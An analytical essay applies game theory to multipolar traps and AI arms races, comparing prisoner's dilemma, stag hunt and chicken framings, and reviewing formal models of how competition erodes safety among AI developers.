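# Multipolar traps with exponential technology: why a race to build AI weapons could end in catastrophe

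## The argument in outline

A multipolar trap is a competition in which each party does best by making a harmful move, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if everyone had refrained. Arms races and overfishing are the usual examples. In 2019 Daniel Schmachtenberger, an independent thinker who works on why civilizations collapse, applied the idea to AI weapons, arguing that once one party builds them, everyone else has to build them too or lose by default. He also argued that people could once recover from the damage such traps caused, but technology keeps increasing each person's power to do harm, and a race may now end in damage that nobody can undo.

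AI weapons are weapons that use AI to select or attack targets, and AI systems that people use to plan, direct or develop attacks, including cyberattacks. Exponential technology is technology whose power for a given cost grows by a roughly constant factor in each period, for as long as the trend lasts. A catastrophe is harm so great that a civilization might not recover from it.

### The conversation of 2019

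Schmachtenberger gave the example on Jim Rutt's podcast, in *EP7 Daniel Schmachtenberger and the Evolution of Technology* (The Jim Rutt Show, August 12, 2019). He mentioned AI weapons in a single clause, alongside two more ordinary cases: manufacturers who switch to a cheaper material that damages the environment, and loggers who fell trees faster than they need to because somebody else will fell them otherwise. The clause is part of a long reply to an objection in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, a rough text that neither man revised.

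Rutt objected, suggesting that societies could keep their competitive markets if they took money out of politics and made firms pay for the damage they do. Schmachtenberger called this "formally impossible" and began his answer with unregulated markets. In such a market, a firm can do something that is very profitable now but bad for everyone in the long run. Customers keep buying and workers keep applying for jobs, so nothing stops the firm, and its competitors have to follow. In the past this produced boom and bust. Firms that dumped their waste in the river earned more than firms that treated it, so the rest began dumping too, the fish died, and somebody built a new business on water purifiers. With many more people and far more power per person, the bust can be too deep to recover from.

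Schmachtenberger presented the argument up to this point as a case for regulation. A state has a monopoly of force, so it can compel everyone under it and restrain all the loggers at once. But states also compete with each other. A country that taxes carbon loses ground to one that does not, and cannot make the other country pay. He said AI arms races pose the same kind of problem, and he cited nuclear weapons as evidence that the problem is real, since nobody, including the United Nations, can force a nuclear-armed member state to disarm. Rutt answered that a country could at least put a tariff on goods from places without a carbon tax. Schmachtenberger replied that Brazil or Russia might keep buying those goods from China, and that voters in the countries with the tariff would see themselves falling behind and demand its repeal.

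He had two more reasons for doubting the law, both applying within a single country. Firms that stand to lose from a rule have the most money to spend on changing it. And small groups with devastating weapons could defy the police much as a nuclear state defies the United Nations, unless the government watched everyone all the time.

Schmachtenberger described pressures that make good rules hard to pass and keep, but they fall well short of proving that regulation must fail, so "formally impossible" is too strong. Some of these pressures, especially lobbying, surely vary in strength between countries. His point about states is stronger because it depends on a plain fact about who can compel whom.

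### Payoffs and choices: an everyday case

The logic of the trap comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* illustrates it with dirty air, where one person's restraint makes too little difference for anyone to notice, including that person. In an invented example, a town has 1,000 drivers, an exhaust filter costs $100 a year, and each car without a filter does 30 cents' worth of harm a year to every driver in town, including its own.

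A payoff is what a party ends up with, gains less losses, under a given combination of choices. One driver's yearly payoffs look like this:

| | The other 999 fit filters | The other 999 do not |
|---|---|---|
| This driver fits a filter | −$100.00 | −$399.70 |
| This driver does not | −$0.30 | −$300.00 |

Going without a filter leaves the driver $99.70 better off in either column, so it is a dominant choice, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. Every driver faces the same table, so nobody fits a filter and each loses $300 a year, although each would lose only $100 if they all fitted one. That outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The cause is an externality, a cost of one party's action that falls on others and that the party therefore ignores. Each unfiltered car does $300 of damage a year, of which $299.70 falls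 on other people.

A $100 fine for driving without a filter is just enough to reverse the choice. Rutt made the same point when he said that the answer to the prisoner's dilemma, the two-party game with this structure, is Tony Soprano, a television gangster who kills whoever breaks the deal. In both cases, an outsider changes the payoffs. But the outsider must be able to reach every player, and no outsider can collect a fine from a nuclear power.

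A driver who fits an exhaust filter loses only $100, whereas a state that forgoes AI weapons may lose a war to a state that builds them. States therefore have a much stronger reason to copy their rivals than drivers do. But that reason is fear of what a rival will do, and "lose by default" describes only the case in which the rival builds. Schmachtenberger did not say whether a state would still gain by building if it could be sure that nobody else would.

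### The premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. When a harmful move brings one rival an advantage, the other rivals copy it, because they lose if they do not.
2. No authority can forbid the move to all of them and enforce the ban.
3. Technology gives more people more power.
4. The harm that the race does grows with that power, until people cannot undo it.

Therefore the race ends in catastrophe unless something binds the rivals.

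Premise 1 is partly conceptual. If the payoffs are as it describes, a self-interested rival will copy, and no experiment could show otherwise. Whether real generals and chief executives face such payoffs is an empirical question, and people can misjudge their own payoffs. Schmachtenberger's evidence was a general observation about innovation: no single invention gives a lasting lead, because rivals see it, take it apart and improve on it.

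Premise 2, that no authority has power over the rivals, is an empirical claim about present institutions. It includes the conceptual point that a monopoly of force does not extend to a party against whom nobody can use that force. The premise is narrower than it looks, because rivals may hold back even without an authority over them, out of mutual fear or because each can check on the others. The conclusion therefore needs its "unless" clause.

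Premise 3 is entirely empirical. Schmachtenberger supported it by comparing people with animals. As lions evolve to run faster, so do gazelles, because mutation and selection act on both, and the most formidable lion is perhaps twice as strong as the average one. Human tools improve far faster than the environment can adapt, and he put a president's capacity to kill at billions of times that of an ordinary citizen. This comparison mostly shows that power has become unequal. Premise 3 also requires that great power is coming within reach of many people, and for that he pointed to drones and to gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population.

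Part of premise 4 is arithmetic, since a quantity that grows by a constant factor eventually passes any fixed limit. The rest is empirical and open to doubt, because better technology also helps people defend against attacks and repair damage, and a trend can flatten out before it reaches the limit. The four premises also don't specify a pace, so someone who accepts them all still can't derive a date for the catastrophe or the probability that it happens within a lifetime.

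### Where the ideas came from

The economist Mancur Olson anticipated part of the argument. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he held that self-interested people will not contribute to a benefit they would all share unless the group is small or something compels them. Rutt brought up the book in 2019 for its account of how small groups with a strong interest prevail over a broad public with a weak one. Schmachtenberger agreed and added that small groups coordinate better than large ones. He did not apply this point to AI weapons, where it partly weakens his argument. Nobody can compel the great powers, but there are only a few of them, and only a few companies lead in AI. By Olson's reasoning, such a group has a better chance of restraining itself than a town full of drivers.

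Many people now associate these traps with Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed their children. The association comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, who used Moloch in *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) to personify competitions that reward whoever sacrifices some other value. Schmachtenberger probably took the term "multipolar trap" from Alexander, but he credited nobody for it in 2019. The two names were in use together by March 2023, when Boeree (2023) interviewed Schmachtenberger in *Misalignment, AI & Moloch* about the pressure that AI adds to an economy built on competition.

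Schmachtenberger's own contribution is the link to technology. His formula is that rivalry multiplied by exponential technology destroys itself. He gave the fuller reasoning on another podcast, Future Thinkers, where he said that win-lose contests have always harmed the loser and whatever the two sides share. He sees weaponized drones as the same kind of thing as catapults and cannon, only far more powerful. If people keep competing in the old way while their capacity for harm multiplies, he argues, the harm must eventually exceed what the world can absorb.

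He has made very large claims for this formula. On The Jim Rutt Show he counted it among three "generator functions", his phrase for causes shared by many different dangers, and said that one could prove that every catastrophic risk results from those three. In the written outline on his website, Civilization Emerging, the more careful claim is that they lie behind *almost* all such risks. The dangers listed there include volcanoes and objects from space, which rivalry between people does not cause. The case about AI weapons does not depend on the larger claim.

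Schmachtenberger already described AI as a race between developers in the 2019 conversation. He said that Elon Musk had helped to found OpenAI out of worry about advanced AI, but later spoke as if he had given up on averting the danger because everyone wanted to be first. The race became central to Schmachtenberger's account when large language models reached the public. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), a conversation with Nate Hagens on Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification, he argued that a technology that brings a competitive advantage becomes "obligate". His example, offered more as a thought experiment than as history, was the plough. A people that refused on principle to whip an ox all day would harvest less food, grow more slowly in number and lose to neighbours who were willing to do it.

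He also saw more of a way out than he had in 2019, when he said that nobody could stop exponential technology and that only a civilization without rivalry would survive it. He now told Hagens that rivals can escape a trap by agreement, and he cited mutually assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side knows that a first strike would bring its own ruin. The difficulty he saw was with agreements between nations, because no police force enforces them and no nation can be sure that the others aren't cheating in secret. He said that OpenAI and then Anthropic both started out of concern for safety and ended up racing. Each developer can reason that it is the ethical one and therefore ought to win.

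In The Great Simplification (2024), he said that every discussion of defence had become a discussion of AI, from choosing targets to planning whole battles. Most of the conversation concerned AI's effects on the climate and the environment, but in the opening part he attacked the reasoning of people who run AI companies. By his account, they believe that nobody can stop everyone from building AI with general abilities beyond the human level, that whoever builds it first will control the future, and that they had therefore better be first. He called this the most extreme case of motivated reasoning he had ever seen. He said that the makers of a technology that might do irreversible harm should have to prove it is safe.

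The first step in the reasoning he attacked is nonetheless very close to premise 2 of his own argument. He wants people to be alarmed by the lack of a common authority and to change it, while the company heads, on his account, take it as settled and feel excused. The four premises don't show which response is right. They do imply that a company that stops alone may achieve little. But each company that races because nobody can stop the others gives the others another reason to make the same argument.

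## What makes a competition a multipolar trap

A competition is a multipolar trap when it meets four conditions:

1. Several parties choose independently, and nobody can command them all.
2. Each party gains by making the harmful move, given what it expects the others to do.
3. If all of them make the move, each ends up worse off than if all had held back.
4. A party that stops alone while the others carry on only makes its own position worse.

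Condition 2 has a strict form and a weak form. In the strict form, a party gains from the move whatever the others do, as the drivers in the invented town gained from going without an exhaust filter. In the weak form, the move is worthwhile only because the party expects the others to make it too. Either kind of race can continue for years even though the people in it regret it. A believable promise can end the weak kind, but the strict kind stops only when somebody changes the payoffs.

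### Alexander's version

Alexander described the trap as a process of selection. People competing for one thing get a chance to gain more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, while those who refuse fall behind or die out. In the end, everyone has made the sacrifice and no one is further ahead than before. In one of his examples, rats settle on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. As the island fills up, one sect gives up art to forage for longer. Fewer of its members starve, so some generations later no rats make art.

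He counts arms races among his examples. A country that spends too little on defence risks invasion by a neighbour that spends more, so nearly all countries pay for weapons that mostly sit unused and give up whatever else the money would have bought. In a race for AI weapons, countries might give up time for testing, or a human decision before each attack.

Alexander's version is broader than the four conditions because selection affects even parties that never compare their payoffs. It probably describes companies better than states, because companies often go bankrupt, while states seldom disappear and have more time to see where a race is leading.

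Alexander named four things that hold traps back. The first is spare resources, which let people keep values that do not help them win. He compared the present age to the period after a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, when the first animals to arrive have plenty to eat until the rest catch up. The second is physical limits, which can make a sacrifice counterproductive. A slave owner who never lets his slaves eat or sleep soon gets less work out of them. The third is that competitors often win by giving people what they want. A coffee plantation that lets its quality or wages fall too far will lose buyers and workers, though it may well use a pesticide that makes its customers ill if they don't know about it. The fourth is coordination, by which he meant enforced agreements. Governments, guilds, friendships and schools all provide it.

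He expected technology to weaken all four restraints. One is already weak against AI weapons, because a government doesn't have to please the people it aims them at, although it must keep its own taxpayers and soldiers willing. Shortages of chips and electricity slow a race but don't reverse it. Restraining the race therefore depends mostly on coordination, which is hardest to arrange between states.

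### Is it only a new name?

Second Renaissance's *Multipolar trap*, an online lexicon entry, objects that the term seems identical to "collective action problem", the usual name for cases in which people fail to act in their shared interest, and asks why Schmachtenberger prefers "multipolar trap". It suggests that the term at most implies many parties, whereas the classic examples have two.

They are largely right. The town of drivers meets all four conditions, and Olson had explained such cases half a century before Alexander wrote. The number of parties doesn't set the term apart either, since only a few states and companies lead in AI. The term does emphasize rivalry. A state that gives up a weapon loses because its rival gains, whereas the drivers were not trying to beat each other. This usefully narrows an old idea but doesn't add a new theory, so what economists know about collective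 action still applies.

Alexander's opening example is a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and where the citizens unite to kill anyone who stops, complains or fails to punish others. Everyone hates the system, but once the others stop enforcing it, nobody gains anything from another shock. The example fits the weak form of condition 2, because the harmful move benefits a citizen only if they expect the others to punish them for stopping. The editors are therefore wrong to call it a classic prisoner's dilemma with more people in it.

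Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply to the essay, argues that in real life somebody would say over dinner that the system is nonsense. The family would agree and would not kill one of their own, each of them would talk to friends, and the rule would collapse. This is plausible because only people's expectations keep the rule in place. Talking would help much less in a prisoner's dilemma.

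### Three games that look alike

When two rivals can each race or hold back, the game they are playing depends on how they rank the four possible outcomes. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is one party's payoff and the second is its rival's.

In a prisoner's dilemma the best result is to race alone:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This party holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
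| This party races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A party that races earns 5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to race, which leaves each with 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had held back. A promise to hold back achieves nothing by itself, because each party would earn more by breaking it.

The blogger at Nintil thinks Alexander reaches such gloomy conclusions because he treats people as wholly selfish, and that making them 95 per cent selfish would be nearly enough to escape. Alexander's fish farm example, which the blogger discusses, can be used to test this. A thousand farms share a lake. Each farm without a filter costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter costs $300 a month. A wholly selfish owner won't buy a filter, because it saves him only $1. If he counted each dollar the others lose as 5 cents of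 his own, the filter would be worth about $51 a month to him, which is still too little. He would have to count their dollars at about 30 cents to buy one. In the table above, a party would have to give its rival's payoff two-thirds of the weight of its own to stop exploiting a rival that held back.

The blogger's better arguments are that people usually deal with the same partners repeatedly, which gives them a reason to behave, that communities develop norms against cheating, and that rivals can merge. In early 2000, PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com were fighting for the same market, and many of PayPal's staff were working 100-hour weeks. The two firms merged because both sides feared a crash in technology shares more than they feared each other, though the blogger admits that this story may be idealised. These arguments are good reasons to expect fewer traps in daily life than Alexander's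 list suggests, but they all describe forms of coordination, which Alexander had already named as a restraint. They also help least between hostile states. The United States and China cannot merge, and a government that wants its rival to fail gives the rival's payoff a negative weight.

The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can bring down a stag together but catch only a rabbit alone. Here the best result is for both parties to hold back:

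| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This party holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| This party races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game has two stable equilibria, one in which both parties hold back and one in which both race. A party that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects a payoff of 5*p* from holding back and 1 + 2*p* from racing, so it should hold back when *p* is greater than one-third. If both parties hold back with a probability of exactly one-third, neither gains by changing, but any small shift in confidence moves them towards one of the other two equilibria. The game is a multipolar trap of the weak kind only when the parties expect each other to race.

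Chicken is the game of two drivers who speed towards each other to see who swerves. The payoffs match the prisoner's dilemma except that a mutual race is a disaster:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This party holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| This party races | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

A party now does best to race if its rival holds back and to hold back if its rival races. In each of the two stable equilibria, one party races and the other gives way. In a third equilibrium, each party chooses at random, racing one time in six, so both race one time in 36. Chicken fails condition 4 because a party whose rival races is better off stopping, even if it stops alone. Chicken is still dangerous because each party wants to convince the other that it will never give way, and both may succeed.

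### Commons, security dilemmas and harmless competition

The lake with the fish farms is a tragedy of the commons, in which many users damage a resource they share. It meets the four conditions, but the owners are not in conflict with each other. When one owner fits a filter, every farm earns $1 more, including his own. In an arms race, by contrast, restraint leaves a party weaker than its rival. A race for AI weapons can combine both problems if the rivals, in seeking an advantage over each other, reduce the safety they share.

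A security dilemma arises when states that want only to be safe frighten each other. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) draws on work by the political scientist Robert Jervis to explain that a country that strengthens its own security often threatens others without meaning to, especially when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The payoffs are usually those of a stag hunt. Neither side would exploit a trusting rival, as each would in a prisoner's dilemma, but neither can prove that it wouldn't.

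AI makes such proof harder to give. A system that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into somebody else's computers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that nobody can count AI the way they count aircraft or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments can therefore assess the same programme and disagree about who is ahead.

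Most competition is not a trap, because it fails condition 3. When two firms improve their products and more people buy from both, neither wishes that both had stood still. Other competition does hurt the competitors but is still worth having. The blogger at Nintil describes makers of cathode-ray tubes who faced falling demand and formed a cartel to shrink production in an orderly way. This freed the makers from a trap, but their customers probably paid more. A government that bans price-fixing deliberately keeps firms in such traps. For the same reason, the argument against a race between AI companies has to be that it endangers everyone, including the people who enjoy cheaper and better models because of it, and not just that it reduces the companies' profits.

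### Which game is a race for AI weapons?

People who defend racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would rather stop but whoever stops alone hands victory to a rival. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. The post is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, but its method works for any weapon that might destroy its owner.

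The teacher compares three possible results with a world in which nobody builds. A builder may win, lose to the other builder, or bring about a disaster that ruins both. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing costs 10 and disaster costs 90. The average payoffs then depend on the chance that whoever builds first causes the disaster:

| Outcome for this party | 5 per cent chance of disaster | 20 per cent chance of disaster |
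|---|---|---|
| Builds alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| Holds back alone | −14 | −26 |

When the probability of disaster is 5 per cent, the payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent they are ordered as in a stag hunt, because building alone is then worse than nobody building. The game changes when the expected value of building alone is zero. If winning is worth *W* and disaster is a loss of *D*, this happens at a probability of *W*/(*W* + *D*), which is 10 per cent here. A party that thinks disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good should stop preferring to build alone at 1 per cent.

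This formula does not include the harm from losing, so, as the teacher stresses, fear of a rival's victory cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear still strongly affects whether a party should hold back. With a 20 per cent chance of disaster, a party in the table should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is above 44 per cent. If the harm from losing were 30 instead of 10, that threshold would rise to about 62 per cent. Parties that fear their rivals more need stronger assurances, even though they would still prefer that nobody built.

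The teacher reports that two company heads, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, have put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. At those odds, an agreement could be stable for anyone who thinks disaster is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. But whether it is stable depends on how the people who decide judge the odds and payoffs, and their private payoffs may differ from their country's. One reader replied to the post that fast progress might save a leader from dying of old age, which would make winning worth far more to that leader.

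Abraham and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion, despite the title of their report. In their model, two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme, and one of them is certain to succeed. Both tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of haste. Cooperation becomes more stable when the risks look larger, although both may still accelerate. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise finds that conditions for cooperation could arise when a model of the race includes risks that build up over time.

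The change can go further than a stag hunt. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint without peer review, let two states choose between racing and pausing for safety. A state that pauses can still win, only more slowly. If a racing state wins, it loses control of its AI with a probability of 15 per cent, an assumption the researchers base on surveys of AI experts. They measure the cost of lost control against the value of a safe win. For two equally capable states, with the loser getting nothing and fairly little left to luck, their formulas give three ranges:

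- Below a cost of about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt.
- Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other races.

The trap disappears in the top range. Doubling the role of luck lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speed then adds less to the chance of winning.

These figures also depend on the belief that nobody escapes the disaster. The teacher and Roussel's group both assume this, which is reasonable for a superintelligence that nobody controls but may not be for other weapons. If the winner in the 20 per cent column expects four out of five disasters to strike only its rival, its own risk is 4 per cent, building alone is worth 6, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. A government that thinks it can shelter from the consequences will race at a level of danger that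 would stop one that doesn't.

The type of game also depends on whether two racers are more dangerous than one. If a single careful builder runs a 2 per cent risk but two hurried ones run 30 per cent, building alone is worth 8, holding back alone about −12 and a mutual race −27. This is a game of chicken, because each side does better to hold back if the other builds.

Which game an AI weapons race resembles depends on the weapon. A general who orders drones that pick their own targets probably sees little risk to his own civilization and expects any accident to happen on the enemy's side, so a prisoner's dilemma is likely. AI that speeds up decisions about nuclear weapons could be far more dangerous when both sides rely on it than when only one does, which suggests a game of chicken. If a system might escape everyone's control, a well-informed government faces the payoffs of a stag hunt.

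### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to show that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence is really a case against one. For the sake of argument, they grant two assumptions. One is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, great enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that states understand this, act rationally and care above all about their own survival. Both are needed to expect a race, since there must be an advantage worth hurrying for and rivals who are likely to pursue it.

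They then ask what a rival would do on those assumptions. China or Russia, seeing an American project near completion, would regard it as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres or chip factories before it was too late, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. The United States could avoid this danger in three ways, and Katzke and Futerman find fault with each:

- Its rivals might not have grasped what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no need to.
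- It might keep the project secret, which is hard to do with enormous data centres.
- Its rivals might expect to win, but that requires a race so close that nobody can spare time for safety.

Espionage adds a further dilemma. If rivals can steal the work, the lead disappears, and if they cannot, they have more reason to attack.

The same assumptions raise the danger of losing control. A system able to defeat every army would also threaten the state that built it. It could bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very suddenly, because otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene. But sudden growth leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. Even a controlled system would give the few people who command it power over their own country. An American victory could therefore destroy the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

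Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their example, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine, which is why they think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

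The reasoning is good, but it proves less than they claim. They chose the 10 as an illustration, and the low threshold of one in nine follows from that choice. They also hold that a "non-negligible" chance of war, lost control or upheaval at home is enough to make both states prefer that nobody builds. But by the formula in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the chance must exceed a level that depends on how much a state values winning. The likelihood of war is also open to dispute. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless, although they think either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself very fast.

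Katzke and Futerman's argument depends heavily on the assumption that states care above all about survival. A state that wants only to survive gains little from superintelligence once its rival has given it up, so it is content to abstain, but a state that wants supremacy still has something to win. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Their argument is therefore weaker against people who want to dominate than against people who would race out of fear. It also does not extend to AI weapons in general. They expect treaties on AI as a whole to fail, because military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart, and suggest separate agreements for autonomous drones and cyberwarfare.

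### Two hard cases

A side that wants to race even if the other stops may still be in a trap, since this is true of both sides in every prisoner's dilemma. But condition 3 fails for a side that would not give up its own programme in return for an end to the other's, because it prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint. Game theorists call this preference deadlock. It can arise when the gain from winning is much larger than the loss from losing and disaster seems unlikely. If winning is worth 10, losing is worth −2 and there is a 1 per cent chance of a disaster worth −90, a mutual race is worth about 3 to each side and mutual restraint is worth 0. Neither side would then gain from a treaty to stop, though the race may harm outsiders.

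Roussel and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which only the side that is behind races. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused, and the harm from losing control is twice the benefit of winning. By their formulas, the laggard raises its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21 if it races while the leader pauses. The leader's payoff falls from 0.88 to 0.51, but it would fall to 0.45 if the leader raced too, so the leader keeps pausing. Condition 4 fails for the leader because it does better by holding back alone. The laggard is taking advantage of the leader's caution, so a promise of restraint from the leader would not stop it. The leader would have to offer it something or threaten it.

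The other hard case is a race based on a mistake, such as overestimating the benefit of being first. If being first brings no lasting advantage and still carries the risks, a state that learns this should stop racing regardless of what its rival does, so it was never in a multipolar trap.

A mistake about the rival is more serious. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. In the United States, meanwhile, a commission that advises Congress recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI with general human-level abilities, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. If the game is a prisoner's dilemma, being wrong about China makes no difference, because the United States would race anyway. In the stag hunt above, the United States gets 3 if it races while China holds back, instead of the 5 it could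 have had by holding back too. Good evidence about China's intentions could still correct the mistake at that point. But China gets 0 while it holds back, so it has a strong reason to start racing too. Once it does, the American belief that China is racing becomes true, and all four conditions hold. Even proof that China had only been responding would not then make it safe for either country to stop alone.

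## How racing lowers safety in formal models

In the games described so far, a party either races or holds back. Real developers choose how much care to take, how fast to go and when to release a system, and they can change course in response to their rivals. Economists and AI researchers have modeled these choices. Their models can show how much safety rivals would give up at a given level of danger, and what would lead them to give up less. The level of danger is itself an assumption, so the models can't be used to estimate how dangerous AI is.

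### A lead divided by enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents the best-known model. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety level. A disaster leaves every team with a payoff of 0.

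A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's safe win. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins safely. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing a safety just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking therefore pays when

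*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can prevent this by choosing a safety of Δ/*e*, and it has no reason to take fewer precautions than that. Its safety therefore equals its lead divided by enmity, with a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.2 gives these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20 per cent |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60 per cent |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80 per cent |

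The same team wins whether or not the teams race. With an enmity of 0.5, racing gives the leader a payoff of 0.4 and the second team 0.2, whereas they would get 1 and 0.5 if both took full precautions. But neither can rely on the other to take them without a binding agreement. The second team would overtake a fully cautious leader, because winning with a safety of just under 0.8 is worth more to it than the 0.5 it would get from the leader's safe win. At an enmity of 1, even an agreement is hard to reach, because the second team gets nothing from a rival's win, however safe, and so loses nothing by racing.

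Sharing the prize has the same effect as reducing enmity. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extend the model so that every team pledges to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives half to causes that all the teams value as much as their own profits, an enmity of 1 works like an enmity of 0.5, and the risk in the bottom row falls from 80 to 60 per cent. If the teams value the donations only 60 per cent as much as their own profits, the risk falls only to 68 per cent.

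### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum means that skill matters more, compared with cutting corners. They consider three states of knowledge: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everything. With a maximum of 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

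| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 per cent | 56 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60 per cent | 72 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80 per cent | 83 per cent | 83 per cent |

In this model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous, for reasons that depend on what the teams know. When every team knows all the capabilities, the gap between the top two teams tends to shrink as more enter, which leaves the leader less room to be careful without losing its lead. When no team knows any capabilities, even its own, each of five teams has only a one-in-five chance of winning. A team's carelessness matters only if it wins, so adding teams gives each one less reason to be careful, while a small cut in safety improves its chances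 as much as it would with fewer teams.

Adding teams can lower the risk of catastrophe, however, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. The weak teams take the biggest risks, but they seldom beat many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge, because splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

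The effect of information surprised them more. In their model, teams are always safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own, because teams that know they are almost level cut their precautions sharply. Knowing everybody's capability is safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and skill matters little, as the top two rows show, but it can be more dangerous in other cases. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the risk is 0 per cent if the teams know no capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both.

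In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought teams were close to complete ignorance about their relative capabilities, since nobody knew how hard powerful AI would be to build or which route would lead there. That is harder to believe now that companies compare their models on public tests. They also recognise that secrecy can destroy the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

### Developers who copy success

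Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assume that developers imitate whoever is doing well, rather than calculating their best choice as the teams in the previous model do. In their simulations, 100 developers race in pairs over many rounds. Some always follow safety procedures, some always ignore them, and some start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. A developer that ignores the procedures moves faster but may suffer a setback and lose everything it has gained.

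When the final prize is close, it matters far more than the income earned along the way. Let unsafe developers work *s* times as fast as safe ones and suffer a setback with probability *p*. Measured against the prize that a lone safe winner would earn in each round, the payoffs are roughly:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| This developer is safe | ½ | 0 |
| This developer is unsafe | *s*(1 − *p*) | *s*(1 − *p*)/2 |

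Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when the risk *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*, but imitation favours safe behaviour only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). If cutting corners makes a developer 50 per cent faster (*s* = 1.5), these limits are about 33 and 78 per cent. At risks between these limits, developers copy each other into unsafe behaviour that leaves them all worse off. At a 60 per cent risk, for example, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Against a safe rival, an unsafe developer earns 0.6 and a safe one earns 0.5. Against an unsafe rival, they earn 0.3 and 0. Above about 67 per cent the game becomes a stag hunt, but unsafe behaviour still spreads at risks up to about 78 per cent because a safe developer earns nothing against an unsafe one.

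When the chance of disaster is below 33 per cent, fast and unsafe development is better for the group, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation would reduce social welfare, by which they mean the developers' average payoff. They find much the same limits when the racers share the damage from a setback, but they do not count harm to anyone outside the race. A government could therefore accept their analysis and still want to regulate a race with a 20 per cent chance of disaster.

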